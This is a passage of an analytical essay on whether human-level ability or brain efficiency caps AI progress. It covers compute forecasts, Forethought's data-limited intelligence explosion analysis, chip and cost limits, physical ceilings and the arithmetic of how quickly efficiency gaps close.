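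Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations a second and expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed roughly on time, but without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that the forecast failed because the computing power AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which nobody can plot on a graph.

He is also confident that a machine could match a person with fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons are slow, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception, while a chip can take a billion steps in a second. A fast machine can do parallel work one step at a time, and it can also speed through work whose steps depend on each other, which a slow machine can't. Cannell replies that a chip working step by step loses much of its advantage because fetching data from memory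 takes time and energy. Both arguments can be right for different tasks.

Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, because it has to pump thousands of ions back across its membranes after each spike. In the contest thread, Cannell answered the same objection by arguing that a synapse needs many particles to do precise analogue work. DaemonicSigil's calculation shows that this explains why a brain built from synapses needs the energy, but not why every computer would.

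The main reply to Yudkowsky is that brain-based forecasting has worked better than he expected. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model included a term for improving algorithms, the kind of knowledge he said forecasters couldn't plot. She set that term far too low, but when John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 revision of her model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky also expected a change of method to upset such forecasts, and that hadn't happened as of early 2026. He was right, however, that Cotra's date was too late.

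Even if AI does arrive in 2030, that will be only weak evidence that the brain figure was right, because the forecast depends mostly on growth rates measured in AI, and the brain figure is little more than a starting guess. Some defenders of the anchors use them only as rough upper bounds. That is safer, but a bound far above what AI turns out to need is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

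### Human performance

The argument for a ceiling at human level is that a language model first learns to imitate text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator would write no better than its sources. Such a model might know as much as thousands of specialists and work much faster, but on any one problem it would do about as well as the best of them.

Reinforcement learning can get past this limit because it rewards results rather than resemblance to a person's work. A program that learns Go by playing against itself gets the same reward for a winning move whether or not a person would have found it. Systems that learn from people can sometimes surpass them too. Cannell notes that trained people score about 95% on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, while the best systems of 2021 scored about 99% after learning from labels that people supplied.

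Mathematical results from 2026 are much stronger evidence against a human ceiling, because no model could have copied answers that nobody had yet. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample. Proof-checking software confirmed the result, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026).

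The models started from centuries of human mathematics, and some of their success may come from making far more attempts than people can, rather than from deeper insight. They still produced results that people had failed to produce. But most work is harder to check than a proof, and a month earlier no model had met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. AI can therefore be above human level in one field and below it in another.

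### Copying and the supply of data

Slow learning is a serious handicap for a person, who can use a skill for only one lifetime. Developers can spread the cost of training a model over every use of every copy:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

If a model costs $1 billion to train and answers a billion questions a day for a year, training adds about 0.27 cents to the cost of each answer. If the model learned a tenth as efficiently and cost $10 billion to train, training would add 2.7 cents, which many users would still pay. A model can therefore be worth training even if it learns far less efficiently than a person, provided enough people want the same skill.

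The argument is weaker when few people need the skill or little data exists. A company with an unusual way of working may have only 20 employees to learn from, and a billion uses elsewhere don't produce more examples of their work. Copying also leaves the running cost unchanged.

Forethought, a research group, argued in 2026 that a shortage of data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. It was analyzing a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. In this scenario, AI would first discover a way to learn from as little data as a person needs, and then use it on the rest of the economy, rather than collect millions of examples of every job for today's methods. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience.

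Forethought thinks a learning method developed on computer tasks would probably also work in the real world, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. The method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers but also works for physics.

Forethought does expect two slowdowns. The first comes at what it calls the "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. Above it, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and then training on the answer. The second comes when AI invents new techniques. Models can work with today's techniques partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them, and a new technique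 would have none.

In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the data problem makes every step take 50% longer, the times become six months and one and a half, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. To cancel the acceleration, the factor by which the data problem slows progress would have to be four times as large for the second step as for the first. Forethought gives reasons to expect this factor to stay roughly constant but has no measurements of it.

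Forethought's argument is weakest on how an explosion would begin. AI research has to be automated first, and Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay this. One reader doubted that an explosion could start before AI learned from as little data as people do, because good judgement about new research has to come from few examples. If so, the explosion couldn't produce the efficient learning method, because it would need that method to start. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of computing could stop the acceleration. Its argument is good evidence that data needn't be a permanent ceiling, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen.

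### Chips, power and money

Resources limit how much AI the world can build and run, even if they don't limit how good AI can become. Cannell calculated that Nvidia's 2021 output had the processing speed of 5 million brains. In the contest thread, Byrnes noted that memory limits might cut this to about 5,000, because a chip as fast as a brain has far too little memory to hold a brain-sized model. Cannell also put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts. Better efficiency raises the resource ceiling, since that much power would run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each, but 250 billion at the brain's 20 watts.

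Cost is likely to slow the growth in training before other limits do. Epoch AI has found that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the largest run cost $1 billion and that growth continued, a run would cost $100 trillion after about nine years, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. Growth in spending therefore has to slow well before then.

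If spending stopped growing, progress would continue, but more slowly. Chips would still deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, and the computing needed for the same capability might still fall sixfold each year as algorithms improve. Effective compute would then grow 8.9-fold a year, instead of about 30-fold. Under the simple model in which each tenfold increase adds about 10 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index would rise by almost 10 points a year rather than 15. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing to test new algorithms.

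Epoch AI estimates that shortages of chips, power and data may not stop growth before 2030. A resource limit can also rise if AI becomes profitable enough to pay for more factories and power stations, so it tends to slow growth rather than stop it.

### Physical law and perfect scores

The laws of physics set a ceiling far above today's chips. If each operation erased eight bits, Landauer's principle would allow about 30 million times as many operations per joule as an Nvidia H100 performs. With today's multiplier circuit designs, the limit would be about 360,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would take 38 years to reach the lower limit and 51 to reach the higher one. Engineering problems of the kind Cannell describes could stop progress much earlier.

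Some tasks have a much closer ceiling. Bubble sort, a simple method that compares items two at a time, can need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, and mathematicians have proved that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee fewer than 8,530. No intelligence could therefore cut merge sort's worst case by more than about 5%. Nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time either, and pre-training loss has a floor because text is also partly unpredictable.

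A system that reaches such a ceiling stops improving on that measure, but it may still improve at everything else. Research, engineering and business have no known perfect score, so we can infer little about AI's effect on them from this kind of limit.

### How fast a gap closes

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly factor)

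Astral Codex Ten cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap closes in ln 1,000 / ln 3 = 6.3 years, and a 1,000,000-fold gap takes only twice as long, 12.6 years. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, sixfold a year, the gaps close in 3.9 and 7.7 years.

The answer changes if the yearly factor changes. In the second row below, the factor starts at 3 and falls to 3^0.9 = 2.7, then 3^0.81 = 2.4, and so on. In the third row, it starts at 3 and rises to 3^1.1 = 3.3, then 3^1.21 = 3.8, and so on.

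| Yearly gain | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always threefold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Threefold, then slowing | 9.4 years | Never |
| Threefold, then accelerating | 5.1 years | 8.5 years |

With slowing gains, the larger gap never closes, because all the improvements multiply to only 3^10, or about 59,000. The size of the gap and the first year's progress are the same in every row, so a gap shows how much improvement is possible, but not how fast it will come or whether it will slow down. If the brain marks the far side of the gap, the calculation also gives no reason for progress to stop there.

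The yearly factor also has to measure the same kind of efficiency as the gap. While chips are expensive and text is cheap, developers have much more reason to save computing than data, so a thousandfold gap in computing could close in six years while a thousandfold gap in data hardly changed. If text ran out, developers would have more reason to save data, and that gap might then close quickly.
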